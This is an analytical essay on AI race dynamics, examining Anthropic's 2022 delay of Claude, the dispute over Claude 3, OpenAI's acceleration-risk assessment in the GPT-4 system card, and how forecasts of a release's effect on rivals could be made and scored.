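Amodei said in 2026 that because Anthropic waited until a competitor had started the race, "probably the world gained a few months". The dates are consistent with his estimate if launching Claude as soon as it was ready would have set off the same reaction. Perrigo writes that Claude finished training in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic had written that it trained the first version in the spring, which would make the interval six months or more.

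It is a large assumption that releasing Claude would have started the same rush as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and a chatbot from an almost unknown company might have attracted as little attention as BlenderBot. Anthropic might also have sold Claude to businesses through an API, as OpenAI had done with its earlier models for two years without starting a comparable rush. In either case, the delay would have gained less than Amodei thinks. Anthropic spent the extra months on safety research, but Google and other developers had no reason to use them to prepare for a race they did not know was coming.

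The case against the delay is that a race began anyway. Perrigo makes this point and adds that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei believes Anthropic "ceded the lead on consumer AI". He compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game much like the one Askell and colleagues used in 2019. In their terms, Anthropic was the only developer to cooperate and was worse off as a result.

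Anthropic's restraint also ended once OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He said that once it had happened, Anthropic did a lot to stay on the frontier. A company that holds back only until a rival releases a model avoids starting a race but still joins it, and as a well-funded competitor it adds to the pressure on the others.

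The Reuters account raises a more awkward possibility, still unproven, that Anthropic helped to start the race without releasing anything. Before the report, a participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's conduct thought it most likely that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this had led in large part to ChatGPT, but gave the theory only about a 30% chance. The four people who spoke to Reuters support part of this theory. They say rumours of a chatbot reached Altman, but they do not say who passed them on or whether anyone at OpenAI knew how good Claude was. Roose's sources had spoken only of "rival companies", and the developers who talked to The Verge did not mention Anthropic.

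Reuters reported that OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If rumours about Claude prompted OpenAI to launch earlier, they would have brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. Anthropic's delay would still have gained about three months compared with releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, but it would have lost about three and a half months compared with keeping Claude secret. The delay can therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the alternative. Both calculations assume that OpenAI would have kept to a plan it had only considered.

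Defenders of Anthropic can reasonably say that OpenAI is responsible for its own choice to launch ChatGPT. A private model that competitors hear about speeds up the field less than a public one with millions of users, but more than no model at all. Keeping a model secret is also difficult when researchers move between a few companies and know one another well.

### The delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which interprets Anthropic's delay as a message to the rest of the industry. Toner, who was still on OpenAI's board, co-wrote it. *Decoding Intentions* argues that governments and companies can show they mean what they say about AI through costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that would cause the sender political, reputational or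 financial harm if it backed down. Any company can easily claim to be careful, so observers learn more from conduct that a careless company would lose too much by copying.

The paper describes four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the outset, for example by building testing facilities. It can accept instalment costs, which it pays in the future. Or it can take on reducible costs, such as investment in more interpretable models, which it pays at once but may recover later.

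*Decoding Intentions* classes the Claude delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue with no plan to win it back through a larger market share. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, which showed that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card, which it considers a less successful signal of commitment to safety. A company risks its reputation somewhat by publishing a frank account of its model's dangers, but it gives up much less than it would by withholding the product.

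This is a persuasive account of what Anthropic gave up, but it is less persuasive in treating the delay as a signal, because Anthropic did not mean to send one. It made no public promise in 2022 that it could later break, and it explained the delay only when it launched Claude. If OpenAI did hear of Claude that November, it took the news as a threat, which is almost the opposite of what a signal of restraint is meant to convey.

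It is also uncertain how much Anthropic expected to lose by holding back Claude. What the sacrifice shows about the company depends on that expectation, and the billions it lost are visible only in hindsight. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but OpenAI's employees expected a very similar product to attract a few tens of thousands of users.

After March 2023, the delay could work as a signal because other developers and governments knew about it. Many people concerned with AI safety treated it as evidence that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money. That reputation helps explain the anger a year later.

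### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. By some measures it was the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Several people said this contradicted what Anthropic's leaders had told them.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest funders, believed the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Gwern came away from the October 2022 conversation believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models and study the best of them privately, but would release only "second-best" ones and wait for another company to raise the public standard before matching it. A later critic of Anthropic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same impression.

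All of these accounts are recollections, and nobody has produced a written promise. The closest statement in *Core views* is that Anthropic held Claude back until the gap between it and public models had narrowed, which describes a single decision about one model. *Core views* also says that safety research requires frontier models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it adopted in September 2023, ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards but does not mention staying behind competitors. In a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic gave a reason to race, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

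Gwern thought the pitch and the promise could be compatible. A company could train the best model, keep it private and release a weaker one, and rivals would know that it could always respond with something better. But other participants in the debate found it hard to believe that a company had raised billions of dollars from investors on a plan never to sell its best product.

One of the two main arguments from Anthropic's defenders was that the company had never committed to not advancing the state of the art. An employee who joined in 2023 had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work, and had never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. The scaling policy had since replaced these loose intentions with explicit conditions.

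The other argument was that Claude 3 had not advanced the frontier by much. Apart from its result on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, it scored only slightly higher than the original GPT-4, then a year old, and lower than a version OpenAI had released in November 2023. On this view, Anthropic had matched a model that a competitor had released long before, as Gwern's version of the policy allowed.

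The two arguments are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own marketing. Critics pointed out that the company had presented Claude 3 as better than its competitors, so either it had pushed the frontier or it had exaggerated. The presentation may affect acceleration risk as much as the scores do, since managers and investors at other companies react to the claim that a rival has taken the lead. The dispute also shows that even a written promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier would settle little unless it named the tests and the versions to compare.

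Critics also objected that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that it would not race, whether or not it had promised anything. Some people had funded or joined the company because they believed this, and it had not corrected them. When a critic raised the matter in person, some Anthropic employees replied that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit policy but might have been something the company was "generally trying to do" a couple of years earlier. Their reply suggests that Anthropic did follow such a practice for a time, then dropped it without telling the people who were relying on it.

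## March 2023: the acceleration assessment for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a system card of about 60 pages. Acceleration is one of 12 risks in the card, and the section on it (2.12) is 11 sentences long. Almost everything outsiders know about the assessment comes from those sentences, so their exact wording matters.

OpenAI first expressed concern about how the "development and deployment" of systems like GPT-4 could affect AI research elsewhere, then defined acceleration risk. One footnote to this passage quotes the Charter on late-stage races, and another cites Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2013 model of AI development as a race.

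OpenAI mentioned development, but its forecasts covered only deployment. Rivals could also have reacted to the news that OpenAI was training the model. Kahn (2023) pointed out in Fortune the day after the launch that people who followed AI had known for at least a year that GPT-4 was coming.

### The forecasting exercise

OpenAI recruited what it called "expert forecasters", chosen for their quantitative track records in forecasting competitions rather than for knowledge of the subject. It explains this criterion in a footnote that cites *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on people with such records. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI uses "expert" in the ordinary sense for the more than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology who tested the model.

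There is a case for choosing forecasters this way. OpenAI's own staff knew more about the industry, but they had a stake in the answer, and specialists are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. But the forecasters had to predict the decisions of a few managers at a few companies, and a good record on elections or oil prices may not help much with that.

OpenAI asked the forecasters how changing features of the launch might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. An indicator is an observable proxy for acceleration, such as the number of months until a rival matches the model. The exercise therefore seems to have consisted of conditional forecasts, or predictions of what will happen if someone makes a given choice. For example, a forecaster could estimate when a rival would match GPT-4 if OpenAI launched it in March, and when if it launched in September. The difference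 between the two dates is the forecaster's estimate of how much the delay would slow the rival.

The features OpenAI varied included the timing of the launch, the communication strategy and the method of commercialisation. The forecasters predicted that "several things" would reduce acceleration, but OpenAI named only two of them, delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI reported no prediction about commercialisation, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters thought it made no difference or OpenAI left the result out.

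GPT-3 is a surprising comparison in a document published in March 2023, because ChatGPT was much more recent and much more famous. The forecasters may have answered before ChatGPT came out, or OpenAI may have wanted to compare GPT-4 with the previous major model. OpenAI did not say when the exercise took place.

OpenAI then qualified the advice about publicity. It had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet communications may do little to limit acceleration risk, especially when a model brings "novel accessible capabilities", meaning new abilities that ordinary people can try for themselves. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description. This is the only finding in the section based on what happened after a real launch. It also weakens the case for the cheaper of the two options the forecasters favoured, since toning down publicity costs a company far less than going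 six months without its best product.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI reported the direction of two effects but not their size. It left out the number of forecasters, their names, the questions, the indicators and the probabilities. The system card's acknowledgements list more than 40 outside testers and 14 readers of drafts by name, but no forecasters, who may have preferred to stay anonymous.

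The published sentence doesn't give the size of the effect, so nobody outside the company can judge whether OpenAI should have waited. If the forecasters expected a six-month delay to set rivals back by five months, OpenAI had a powerful way to slow the race and declined to use it. Launching in March was easy to defend if they expected the delay to set rivals back by two weeks.

The missing indicators matter just as much, because a delay can appear to reduce acceleration on one indicator and increase it on another. Suppose a rival would release an equally capable model in March 2024 whatever OpenAI did. Delaying GPT-4 until September 2023 would not change the rival's release date, but it would cut the time the rival took to catch up from 12 months to six, making the rival seem faster. The forecasters thought a delay would reduce acceleration, so they or OpenAI must have had some measure in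 mind, but it could have been either of these or something quite different, such as investment in rival companies.

OpenAI defined acceleration risk to include falling safety standards and bad norms as well as shorter timelines, but it reported only that the two changes would "reduce acceleration". If the indicators all concerned speed, the exercise did not assess whether rivals would test their models less carefully. OpenAI also did not disclose what it told the forecasters about GPT-4. They would have needed some idea of how good the model was, which was still secret in early 2023, to predict how strongly rivals would react.

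OpenAI was far more open about another set of predictions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, describes how the company forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some of them trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated from the smaller models. The constant *c* is the error that remains however much computing power the developer adds. Before training ended, OpenAI also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, and OpenAI reported the main miss, which was that GPT-4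 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The technical report shows how OpenAI made those predictions and where they went wrong. Predicting how Google's managers will behave is much harder than extending a curve, so nobody should expect forecasts of acceleration to be as accurate. OpenAI could still have disclosed those forecasts in the same way.

Other organisations have published more about similar exercises. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, and published the events it asked about. In one question, it asked them to suppose that by 2027 AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks, and to estimate the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed. METR was studying acceleration in the other sense, the automation of AI research, but the same form of question would work equally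 well for a model release.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for withholding some of this. Its questions to forecasters could have revealed launch plans, and an estimate of how far behind each rival was might have encouraged a race. Those reasons don't apply to the number of forecasters or to a rough range for the effect of delaying the release.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting that independent forecasters had favoured a later launch, which a company that only wanted to look good would have left out. It also admitted that its approach was "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

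### The study of international stability

In a separate evaluation, described in section 2.12, OpenAI looked at GPT-4's effect on international stability and the structural factors that intensify acceleration. It concluded that the model's international impact was most likely to come from increased demand for competitors' products in other countries.

OpenAI did not explain how this would happen, but it could happen in several ways. A government that sees what GPT-4 can do may want a domestic equivalent that it can control. A bank or hospital may want the same abilities from a supplier that stores data locally. People in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer its service can see the demonstrations but have to buy from someone else. In each case, GPT-4 creates demand that OpenAI does not meet. Domestic developers can then raise money to meet it, even if they learn nothing about how GPT-4 works.

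OpenAI also mentioned a "lengthy list" of structural factors that can speed up AI development, and gave four examples:

- government innovation policies
- informal alliances between states
- tacit knowledge passing between scientists
- existing formal export control agreements

Tacit knowledge is know-how that researchers pick up by doing the work and rarely write down, such as how to rescue a training run that has started to fail. It spreads when people change jobs or talk to one another, so a company can't contain it just by publishing less. Export controls are a surprising item on the list, because governments adopt them to slow other countries down. OpenAI may have meant that a country expecting to lose access to foreign technology has a stronger reason to build its own, or that members of a control agreement share more freely with one another, but the card is unclear about which.

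Unlike the launch date and publicity considered in the forecasting exercise, which OpenAI could choose, these four factors included things it had little influence over, such as industrial policy and alliances. Studying them can help a developer work out where a release is likely to have the most effect, but not what to do about it. OpenAI did not connect the two pieces of work, for example by asking whether opening GPT-4 to fewer countries would raise or lower demand for competitors.

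OpenAI published even less about this study's method than about the forecasts. The system card does not show whether the study relied on interviews, historical cases or staff discussion, or how OpenAI came to rank demand for competitors' products above other effects.

### The staff behind the work

The technical report lists "acceleration forecasting" as a separate piece of work and credits it to Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. The names are in alphabetical order, so they do not show who led the project. The report also credits all four with testing GPT-4 and working on the system card, which suggests that acceleration forecasting was only part of their job.

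Kokotajlo was already known for forecasting. A year before joining OpenAI's policy team, he published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later judged it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. The same article reports that Kokotajlo was limited in what he could predict publicly while he worked at OpenAI.

Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which researched AI and global stability, according to Lawfare's short biography *Sarah Shoker*. OpenAI credits only Shoker with testing GPT-4 for risks to national security and the spread of weapons. Shoker therefore probably contributed to the stability study, although OpenAI does not name the study's authors. O'Keefe helped write a 2020 paper on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable, a standard that section 2.12 does not meet.

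None of the four seems to have described the exercise publicly since. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and became one of the best-known forecasters of AI progress, but his later writing is about when powerful AI will arrive.

### Six months or eight

According to section 2.12 of the card published at launch, acceleration risk was "one of the reasons" OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4. A later revision of the card changed the figure to six months.

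OpenAI used the shorter figure from the first day. It wrote in its launch post, which Willison quotes, that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from its testing programme and from ChatGPT. Ryan Lowe, who helped to lead OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that after pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), the company spent about six months making the model safer and easier to use. OpenAI may have revised the card to match these accounts.

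OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and it worked on the model and the launch plan from early that month. The time from then until the release on 14 March 2023 was a little over seven months, which falls between the two figures of six and eight months. The eight-month figure is therefore either rounded up or a count of every calendar month from August to March. The six-month figure may cover only fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users.

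| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI begins to recruit outside testers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on an older model |
| February 2023 | Microsoft begins to open its new Bing chatbot to users |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing already uses it |

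GPT-4 was still unfinished during those months. When OpenAI wrote that the model had finished training, it almost certainly meant pre-training. A model that has only been pre-trained is hard to use, and much of the work that makes it safer also makes it more pleasant to talk to. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and to state fewer falsehoods, and customers would have wanted the greater accuracy anyway. The company was still testing the launch version four days before the release.

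Acceleration risk could account for any part of the seven months before release, or for none of it. If fine-tuning took six months and OpenAI would have done it anyway, only about a month remains, which ordinary launch preparations could easily fill. Alternatively, OpenAI might have released a rougher model in the autumn if it had not worried about rivals. OpenAI's wording supports neither version, because the company could have been sincere about this concern even if it didn't change the release date.

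Reporters later learned that in November 2022 OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, which it did. If the forecasters gave their advice after November, it seems to have had little effect on the launch date.

The Bing chatbot also shortened the wait by letting rivals and customers see some of what GPT-4 could do about a month before OpenAI announced it, although they had no official confirmation of which model they were using.

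The release of ChatGPT probably sped up the race more than the delay to GPT-4 may have slowed it. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months, partly, it said, because of acceleration risk. In the middle of that period, it launched ChatGPT, the product that most alarmed its competitors. Lowe told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users then helped to improve GPT-4.

### Which of the forecasters' options OpenAI took

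OpenAI did not state which of the forecasters' suggestions it adopted, but most of the answer is visible in the launch.

| Feature of the launch | What the forecasters predicted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration | Launched in March 2023 |
| Publicity | A quieter launch than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration | Publicised exam results, gave interviews and demonstrations |
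| Commercialisation | OpenAI reported no prediction | Sold access to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and through its API |
| Technical disclosure | OpenAI did not list it among the features it varied | Withheld the model's size, data and training methods |

OpenAI did not delay the release until September. Whether it limited publicity is harder to judge. In January, Altman had tried to lower expectations, calling the GPT-4 rumour mill "a ridiculous thing" and predicting that people would be disappointed. But in the abstract of the technical report, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Its researchers also gave Kahn an interview and a demonstration, in which the model summarised an article using only words that began with "g".

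By then, OpenAI probably couldn't have launched GPT-4 quietly. Guzman (2023) called the model "much anticipated" in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, published on launch day, and described its release as the latest salvo in a heated competition between technology companies. Reporters would have written about GPT-4 even if OpenAI had announced it in a single paragraph. That supports OpenAI's warning about the limits of quiet communications, but it doesn't explain why the company promoted the exam scores, which made it easy for rivals and their investors to see how far ahead it was.

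At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4's image input only through Be My Eyes, a mobile app for people with impaired vision. Such a restriction could slow rivals a little by letting fewer people compare products. OpenAI did not connect it with acceleration, and it could equally have reflected concerns about privacy or a shortage of computing power.

Soon after the release, one critic in an online discussion of the system card wrote that OpenAI disliked arms races for all the right reasons but was not acting accordingly. The critic accepted that the company had explained its doubts about quiet communications, but objected that it had not explained why it rejected a further six-month delay, which its own forecasters thought would help.

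The critic guessed that, after waiting eight months, OpenAI saw only a small extra benefit in waiting another six. Another participant replied that it was unclear from the card how long OpenAI had already delayed because of the forecasters. The word "further" implies that OpenAI regarded the time already spent as a delay, so it may have followed part of the advice and declined the rest. A third objection, by contrast, was that the length of the period does not show that OpenAI gave anything up, because if it had launched after 12 months, it could have written that it spent 12 months on safety.

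The guess about diminishing returns is plausible but needs an argument. By March 2023, rivals were already racing and knew that people wanted chatbots, so a further delay could not have kept that from them. But they did not know how much better a larger model would be until GPT-4 was released. Judging whether six more months of uncertainty would have slowed them requires estimates that OpenAI did not share.

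OpenAI came closest to an explanation in a later part of the card, where it described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. This could explain a decision not to wait, but OpenAI did not apply it to the forecast. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, defended the release to Kahn by pointing to the model's safeguards, the rules for users and the monitoring of abuse, which he said "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed". All of these concern what users might do with GPT-4, not whether its release might prompt a competitor to cut its own testing short.

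A delay would also have kept a better model from customers, deprived OpenAI of revenue and feedback, and possibly let a less careful company reach the same level first. These are respectable reasons to launch. But OpenAI had raised the possibility of a delay and reported the evidence for it, and a single sentence explaining why it launched anyway would have let readers assess its reasoning.

### Withholding how GPT-4 was built

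OpenAI published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4, a step that could slow its rivals considerably. In 2020 it had described GPT-3's design and training in detail, but in the GPT-4 report it withheld the model's size and architecture, the training hardware and computing power, how the dataset was built, and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

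Those reasons can support the same decision and still be different motives. OpenAI did not argue in the report that secrecy would reduce acceleration risk as well as protect its sales, and it did not mention technical secrecy in section 2.12.

Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI was being secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models had abilities that could easily do great harm. The secrecy is therefore hard to count as a response to the acceleration assessment, even though it probably slowed imitation more than anything else OpenAI chose to do at launch.

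Many researchers objected. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the software company Nomic AI, joked that the decision had shut the "open" in OpenAI, and complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training data. Outsiders who want to check a model for bias, or find out whether its training data included the exam questions it was tested on, need some of the information a competitor would use. OpenAI answered by promising further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

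Others welcomed the secrecy because it might slow the race, but disagreed about how long the details would stay secret. Some expected them to leak within weeks or months, as staff moved to other labs or engineers worked out the design from clues in the report. One commenter replied that informed guesses were a poor basis for spending a billion dollars. The commenter argued that a company not yet committed to building such a model would want exact formulas and results, including a record of what had failed, and that publishing them might have brought a new competitor into the race months or years earlier. This argument fits the evidence from GPT-3, whose published details seem to have mattered most to groups not already at the frontier.

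Established labs had less need of a recipe, but they learned from the GPT-4 Technical Report that OpenAI could predict important parts of a very large model's performance from small models before paying for the full training run. Managers deciding whether to approve such a run worry most that the money will be wasted. OpenAI kept its methods secret but published a curve that gave those managers reason to expect that a larger model would likely perform as planned.

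## How the effect of a release can be forecast and checked

OpenAI described its GPT-4 forecasting exercise only in outline, but its description implies a procedure any developer could follow. The developer lists the ways it could release the model and chooses indicators of acceleration. It then asks forecasters to predict each indicator under each option, compares the predictions across options, and weighs the differences against the disadvantages of waiting.

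The options need to be specific. "A quieter launch" could mean a shorter blog post or a launch without any test scores, and if two forecasters imagine different things, their answers can't sensibly be combined. It also helps to include some options that differ in only one respect, so that the developer can tell whether the date or the publicity made the difference. The number of predictions grows quickly. Three dates, two levels of publicity and two forms of access make 12 options, and with four indicators each forecaster has to make 48 predictions.

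One indicator is the number of months until a rival matches the model on a named set of tests. This measures the rival's speed but not its safety standards, so a developer could also forecast how many weeks outside testers will get with the rival's next model, or whether the rival will publish a system card on launch day.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a finished model and can release it today or in six months. The forecasters' median estimate is that a rival will match the model 12 months from today if the developer releases it now, and 15 months from today if it waits.

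The delay therefore sets the rival back three months. It also cuts the developer's public lead from 12 months to nine, because the model comes out in month six and the rival catches up in month 15. A company could cite the first figure to justify the delay or the second to justify releasing without it.

Now suppose that the forecasters look more closely and see a 60% chance that the rival's date would not move at all, perhaps because it has already bought its chips and fixed its schedule. The three-month shift applies only in the remaining 40% of cases, so the expected effect of the delay is

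0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months.

| If the developer waits six months | Probability | Rival matches the model | Rival's date moves by | Public lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's schedule is fixed | 60% | Month 12 | 0 months | 6 months |
| Rival responds to the release | 40% | Month 15 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Expected value | | Month 13.2 | 1.2 months | 7.2 months |

The developer has to check whether the forecasters' three months is already an average over the cases where the rival responds and where it doesn't. If it is, a rival that responds would have to slip by 7.5 months, which is longer than the delay itself and hard to believe. Reporting only a median would also mislead, because a 60% chance of no movement makes the median shift zero, and a reader would conclude that waiting achieves nothing.

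If waiting costs $50 million a month in lost sales, a six-month delay costs $300 million. That is $250 million for each month by which the developer expects to slow its rival, compared with $100 million if the three-month shift were certain. Whether a month is worth that much depends on what safety researchers and governments would do with it, and on what users would lose during the delay. The forecasters can't settle that, but the developer needs their estimates to know how much waiting is likely to slow its rival.

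### The option nobody takes

The procedure's main weakness is that the developer can take only one option. If it releases the model today, nobody will see what the rival would have done after a delay.

Forecasters earn trust through their scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gives it 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule strictly proper.

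If the developer releases today, it can later score the forecasts about releasing today but not those about delaying. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that no strictly proper scoring rule can evaluate forecasts about actions the decision-maker rejects. The estimated effect of a delay is the difference between a forecast for releasing today and a forecast for delaying, so at least one of the two can never be tested.

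A forecaster can also exploit this gap. Suppose the developer promises to choose whichever option gives the rival the lower chance of catching up within a year, and a forecaster believes that chance is 95% after a release today and 50% after a delay. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the developer delays, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that the chance after a delay is 99%, the developer releases today. The forecaster then expects a score of about 0.05, and nobody tests the false claim. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always taking the option with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty, whatever scoring rule the decision-maker uses.

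The standard fix is to make some decisions at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on any number from 1 to 19, the decision-maker cancels all bets and chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the decision-maker flips a coin to choose the action, and the bets count.

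Few boards would accept a 5% chance that a coin flip decides when the company launches a frontier model, its most important product. A developer could more easily randomise small decisions, such as whether a minor update gets a demonstration video, and see which forecasters predict well how rivals respond. A good record on minor updates would be some evidence of skill, though rivals may respond very differently to a major model.

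Better scoring rules only partly help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best in the forecast. It proves that no proper scoring rule can then guarantee honest forecasts for the other actions, but it finds a rule under which a forecaster does best by steering the decision-maker to the best action and reporting honestly on that action. A developer using such a rule would have more reason to trust its panel's recommendation than the panel's estimate of how much worse the alternative would have been.

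Another approach is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points by predicting the median answer of another skilled group. The other group's answer exists whichever launch date the developer chooses, so the developer can score the forecasts for every option. But if both groups make the same mistake about how Google's managers think, both will score well.

### Reasons and effects

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a choice. Dynomight compares this to mistaking correlation for causation, because a forecast of what will happen if a company delays a release also reflects the reasons it would delay.

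Suppose a rival will match the model in either 12 or 18 months, with equal odds, and nothing the developer does will change the date. The developer knows a good deal about the rival and feels safer waiting to release when the rival is slow. It waits 80% of the time if the rival will take 18 months and 20% of the time if the rival will take 12.

Forecasters who understand this will treat a delay as a sign that the rival is slow. Their average forecast is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 12 = 16.8 months if the developer delays and 13.2 months if it does not. Waiting has no effect in this example, but the 3.6-month gap makes it look substantially beneficial.

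A real delay could have many causes that also affect rivals, such as government pressure on the whole industry to slow down or a chip shortage. The developer can reduce the problem by giving forecasters the information about rivals that it will use in its own decision, and by asking them to imagine that a coin toss sets the date. It can also ask for separate forecasts for each likely cause, such as one set assuming a chip shortage and another assuming normal supply. Dynomight dislikes this remedy because it works only if the questioner has thought of every shared cause and defined each one well.

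FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, now lets customers ask explicitly for the effect of a choice, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). That makes the question clearer, but Alexander accepts that there is no fully reliable way to grade the answer afterwards.

### Secrecy, indicators and incentives

To predict how rivals will respond to a model, forecasters need its test results, its price and the launch plan, and ideally some time using it. A leak of any of this information could cause the acceleration that the forecast is meant to assess.

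A developer can keep forecasts about a release confidential by using a small panel bound by confidentiality agreements. One participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament later wrote that they had declined to answer a question about a benchmark because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. At least one skilled forecaster therefore had confidential information about GPT-4 well before its launch, though this doesn't show that the person took part in OpenAI's exercise. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between professionals and AI systems, and keeps it private while it is under way so that the AI systems can't copy the professionals' answers.

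Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. A developer could deposit its questions and forecasts with an independent body and publish them a year after launch, when the launch plans would no longer be sensitive.

Indicators can also fail because a forecasting question becomes impossible to resolve. A survey reviewed by the research organisation Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so the question was never resolved. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. A question about when a rival "matches" a model should specify the tests, the versions of both models and a fallback in case a test falls out of use, and it should rely on measurements that neither company controls.

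People may also skew their forecasts to get the decision they want. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that reward honest forecasts even from experts with a stake in the outcome. A developer might need such rules if it consulted its own staff, who may own shares in the company, or safety advocates who would welcome any delay.

Scoring rules for experts don't change the incentives of the developer that hires them. The developer chooses the questions, sees the answers first and can publish only the convenient ones. It could limit its own discretion by letting an outside group write the questions and by stating in advance how large an expected slowdown would persuade it to wait. A developer may hesitate to take either step because it would lose some freedom over its most valuable launch.

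### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The best evidence on skilled forecasters and AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the participants were 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts. Over four months they made predictions, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers in teams.

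The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
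| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI. This suggests that OpenAI would have been safer with a mixed panel than with forecasters chosen only for their track records.

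Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not beat the rule either. The comparison somewhat favors simple rules, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Still, a developer that commissions forecasts of how soon a rival will catch up should first work out how long rivals took in the past, and ask its forecasters to explain any departure from that figure.

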